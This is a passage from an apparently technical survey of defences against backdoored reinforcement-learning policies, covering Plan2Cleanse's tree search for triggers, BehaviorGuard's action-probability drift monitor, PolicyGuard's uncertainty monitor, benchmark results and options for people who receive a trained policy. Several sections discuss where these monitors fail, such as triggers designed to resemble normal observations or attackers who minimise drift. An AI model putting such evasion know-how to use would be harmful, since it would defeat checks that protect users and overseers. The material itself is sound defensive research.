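*Plan2Cleanse* needs a simulator but no access to the policy's weights. It builds a tree of possible opponent moves instead of training an opponent. Each node is a game state, and each branch is a move the search has tried from that state.

Each search step starts by following the tree down to a state at its edge. With a fixed probability, the search tries a random move there. Otherwise, it samples a move that is closer to the most damaging move so far than to any other move already tried. Suppose moves are numbers between −1 and 1, the search has tried −0.6, 0.2 and 0.8, and 0.2 did the most damage. The search then samples the next move from between −0.2 and 0.5. As it tries more moves, this interval shrinks and the search concentrates on the most promising area.

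The simulator plays the move, and the suspect policy responds. The search records the damage r, which is the suspect's reward with its sign reversed, and then simulates the rest of the sequence to estimate the later damage D. Every move on the path gets the new value

max(old value, r + γD).

If the old value is 3, r = 1, D = 10 and γ = 0.9, the new value is the larger of 3 and 1 + 0.9 × 10, which is 10. An average would give 6.5, and averaging over many harmless attempts could hide a rare trigger. Taking the maximum also keeps high values that occurred by chance, so the method replays each candidate to check that it works reliably.

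The table shows the share of 500 searches that found a trigger within 1,000 episodes. In the mobile network, a malicious phone sends signal patterns to the policy that controls the base stations. The three rows for the mobile network differ in how often the trigger takes effect.

| Task | Random moves | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant race | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Humanoid race | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
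| Mobile network, usually takes effect | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Mobile network, sometimes takes effect | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Mobile network, rarely takes effect | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

Random moves did about as well as PolicyCleanse in the ant race, so a wide range of moves must activate those backdoors. The search found no triggers in normal agents. In a separate test with noisy rewards, it raised no false alarms in 100,000 episodes.

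The same simulator can protect a policy while it runs. If the opponent's move falls in a region the search has marked as dangerous, the defence simulates 500 short continuations. In each one, it adds noise to the policy's first few actions and then lets the policy act normally. It then plays the first action of the best continuation. In the humanoid race, this raised the win rate under attack from 34.7% to 53.3%. A normal agent won only 47.0%, so some of the gain probably came from planning ahead rather than from removing the backdoor. With ants, the protected agent won 31.3% of games, fewer than the 40.3% after retraining with PolicyCleanse. In the mobile network, the data rate stayed above 11.5 gigabytes per second, close to the normal 12.1. Each corrected humanoid action takes about 2,000 simulated steps, and a trigger that the search missed won't set off the replanning.

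The triggers included random sequences of moves, signal patterns, pixel patches and limb movements such as bending an arm or leg. *Plan2Cleanse* measures the real triggers' average distance from normal sequences as 2.4 for ants and 3.7 for humanoids. Without the typical distance between two normal sequences for comparison, these figures don't show how closely the triggers resembled normal play.

For Atari games, the method covers one cell of the screen at a time and keeps the frames where covering exactly one cell changes the policy's action. The cell containing the patch usually accounted for 70% to 94% of these frames. A natural trigger would probably be harder to locate this way, because covering an ordinary object such as the ball can also change the action.

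### Monitoring action probabilities

BehaviorGuard, the method of Yu and colleagues, uses only the policy's action probabilities. From clean runs, it records the average μ and standard deviation σ of each action's probability p. At every later step, it computes a drift score:

½ · Σ ((p − μ)/σ)², summed over all actions.

If two actions each have an average probability of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 score 1, and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 score 16.

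To judge a whole run, the method combines the average drift with the share of steps that have unusual drift scores. The threshold for this combined score is the 95th percentile of clean runs, so about 5% of clean runs should raise a false alarm. To intervene during a run, the method waits until five steps in a row exceed the 95th percentile for single steps. Then, with probability 0.5, it replaces the policy's action with the most common action at the same point in clean runs.

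The tests covered four Atari games, three contests between simulated bodies and a cooperative combat game. The area under the curve was above 0.90 in Atari and 0.96 to 0.98 in the contests. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the method detected 88% to 92% of triggered episodes in the contests, but only 45% to 52% without an extra measure of how abruptly the drift changes.

Intervention raised the triggered score in Breakout to 518, higher than the 445 the unprotected policy scored without a trigger. In the contests, it brought win rates back to roughly normal.

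All the triggers were patches, textures or opponent moves. One trigger appeared in each corner of the screen in turn, which tests timing, but the trigger is still conspicuous. None of the experiments included an attacker who tries to minimise drift.

The score ignores the situation, which could be a serious weakness in a lava room. Suppose an agent always acts with certainty and, in clean runs, moves forward 70% of the time, turns left 15% and turns right 15%. An ordinary left turn scores 4.1, while walking forward into lava scores 0.4. The replacement action also ignores the situation, and the usual seventh move is of little use in a room whose layout changes every time. Waiting for five unusual steps would be too late if the first wrong step ends the episode.

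Yu and colleagues also report that backdoored policies drift even when no trigger is present, because the two tasks interfere with each other. A user could check for this drift before deployment, but would need a trusted policy for comparison, since a baseline recorded from the suspect policy would already include the drift.

### Monitoring uncertainty about each step

*PolicyGuard* takes the situation into account by judging each observation together with the action that follows it. It trains a Gaussian process, a statistical model, on 20,000 clean episodes. The model predicts an episode's final reward and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction, which is generally higher for steps unlike those in the training data. The defender needs only the policy's observations and actions.

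The model takes complete episodes as input, which aren't available while the policy is still running. The method therefore joins the steps so far to the endings of recorded clean episodes, calculates the current step's uncertainty for each combination, and averages the middle half of the results.

Resemblance affects this signal directly. With a single clean example at distance d and no noise, the uncertainty is

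1 − exp(−d²/γ²),

where γ here is the distance over which the model treats steps as related. At d = 2γ the uncertainty is 0.98, but at d = 0.1γ it is only 0.01. A triggered step can still stand out if its observation looks ordinary, because the action may be one that the policy never takes in that situation. Whether it does depends on the features the model has learned.

The paper presents a theorem that triggered steps have higher average uncertainty than clean ones. This assumes that the features of triggered steps lie farther from the model's reference points, which may not be true for a natural trigger. The printed proof also has a gap, because greater distance doesn't always mean more uncertainty. For example, if two reference points have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, a step with a similarity of 0.9 to both has an uncertainty of 0.15, but a step farther from both, with similarities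 of 0.89 and 0.65, has an uncertainty of only 0.09.

The average area under the curve was 0.856 across three Atari games with pixel patches as triggers and 0.859 across four contests with random opponent moves as triggers. None of these triggers were chosen to resemble clean observations.

The paper doesn't give a rule for setting the alarm threshold. In its tests on the inception attack, the method caught 75% of triggered steps in Pong and 80% in Breakout, with false alarms on about 10% of clean steps. At that rate, a clean episode of 200 steps would produce about 20 false alarms. The tests used only the first four steps after a trigger, on the grounds that these agents need at least seven bad steps to fail.

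### What resemblance should change

If a natural trigger causes obvious harm, reward-based methods should still detect the harm once they find the trigger, but finding it may be harder. BIRD narrows its search to small, solid patches, whereas a natural trigger can be any arrangement or sequence that the environment allows. None of the five methods above has a published test on triggers designed to resemble clean observations, so the rest of this argument is inference.

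The search should be easier the more loosely the policy recognises its trigger. In the coloured corridor, if an agent reacts when any four of the nine trigger squares match, a user has a 95% chance of encountering a failure within about 60 ordinary episodes. Reaching the same chance takes about 2,600 episodes if the agent needs six matching squares, and about 30 million if it needs all nine.

A guided search could do much better if the probability of the wrong choice rises a little with each matching square. The defender could then change one square at a time and keep the changes that raise this probability. For nine known squares with five alternative colours each, that takes at most 45 trials. But adding near-misses to training, which reduces false activation, may also remove the gradual rise that guides the search.

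An experiment in *PolicyGuard* supports this reasoning. It replaced learned backdoors with a fixed rule that switches to a losing policy only when the trigger is present, so a search has no partial response to follow. PolicyCleanse's area under the curve fell from 0.718 to 0.503, no better than guessing.

Reese and colleagues did test another method, Universal Trojan Signatures, on a natural trigger. It measures how strongly the policy's outputs respond to small changes in clean observations and how varied its actions are, then trains a classifier on these measurements from agents known to be normal or backdoored. They report good results on agents from both LavaWorld and Randomized LavaWorld, where the trigger is a pattern of ordinary lava. The defender needs the policy's weights and a collection of labelled agents. The classifier might also learn incidental differences between the two groups,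 such as how long each agent trained.

### Options for someone who receives a trained policy

Someone with access to the training process can inspect the data for similar observations that earned opposite rewards. Calculating the rewards independently helps, but Daze showed that a malicious simulator can plant a backdoor without changing the rewards, so the simulator has to be trustworthy too. Training a second policy in a trusted simulator takes a lot of compute, but that policy can replace the first if the first looks suspicious, or otherwise serve as a baseline for monitoring it.

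A user who has only the finished policy and a simulator can sensibly start by running many ordinary episodes and examining every failure. In Randomized LavaWorld, running about 5,700 rooms gives a 95% chance that at least one contains the exact cross, though the agent must also see it. The user can then run a tree search for rarer triggers. If they also have the weights, they can retrain the policy on any triggers they find, then repeat the search because a reconstructed trigger may differ from the real one.

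A user who has only the deployed system can record its normal behaviour and watch for departures, although the recordings may already contain the trigger. PolicyGuard's 20,000 clean episodes could take a long time to collect on a real machine. Limits that don't depend on the policy, like those of the TurtleBot's safety controller, can protect the system from the first day. They can't stop harmful behaviour that stays within the limits, such as a robot driving safely to the wrong place.
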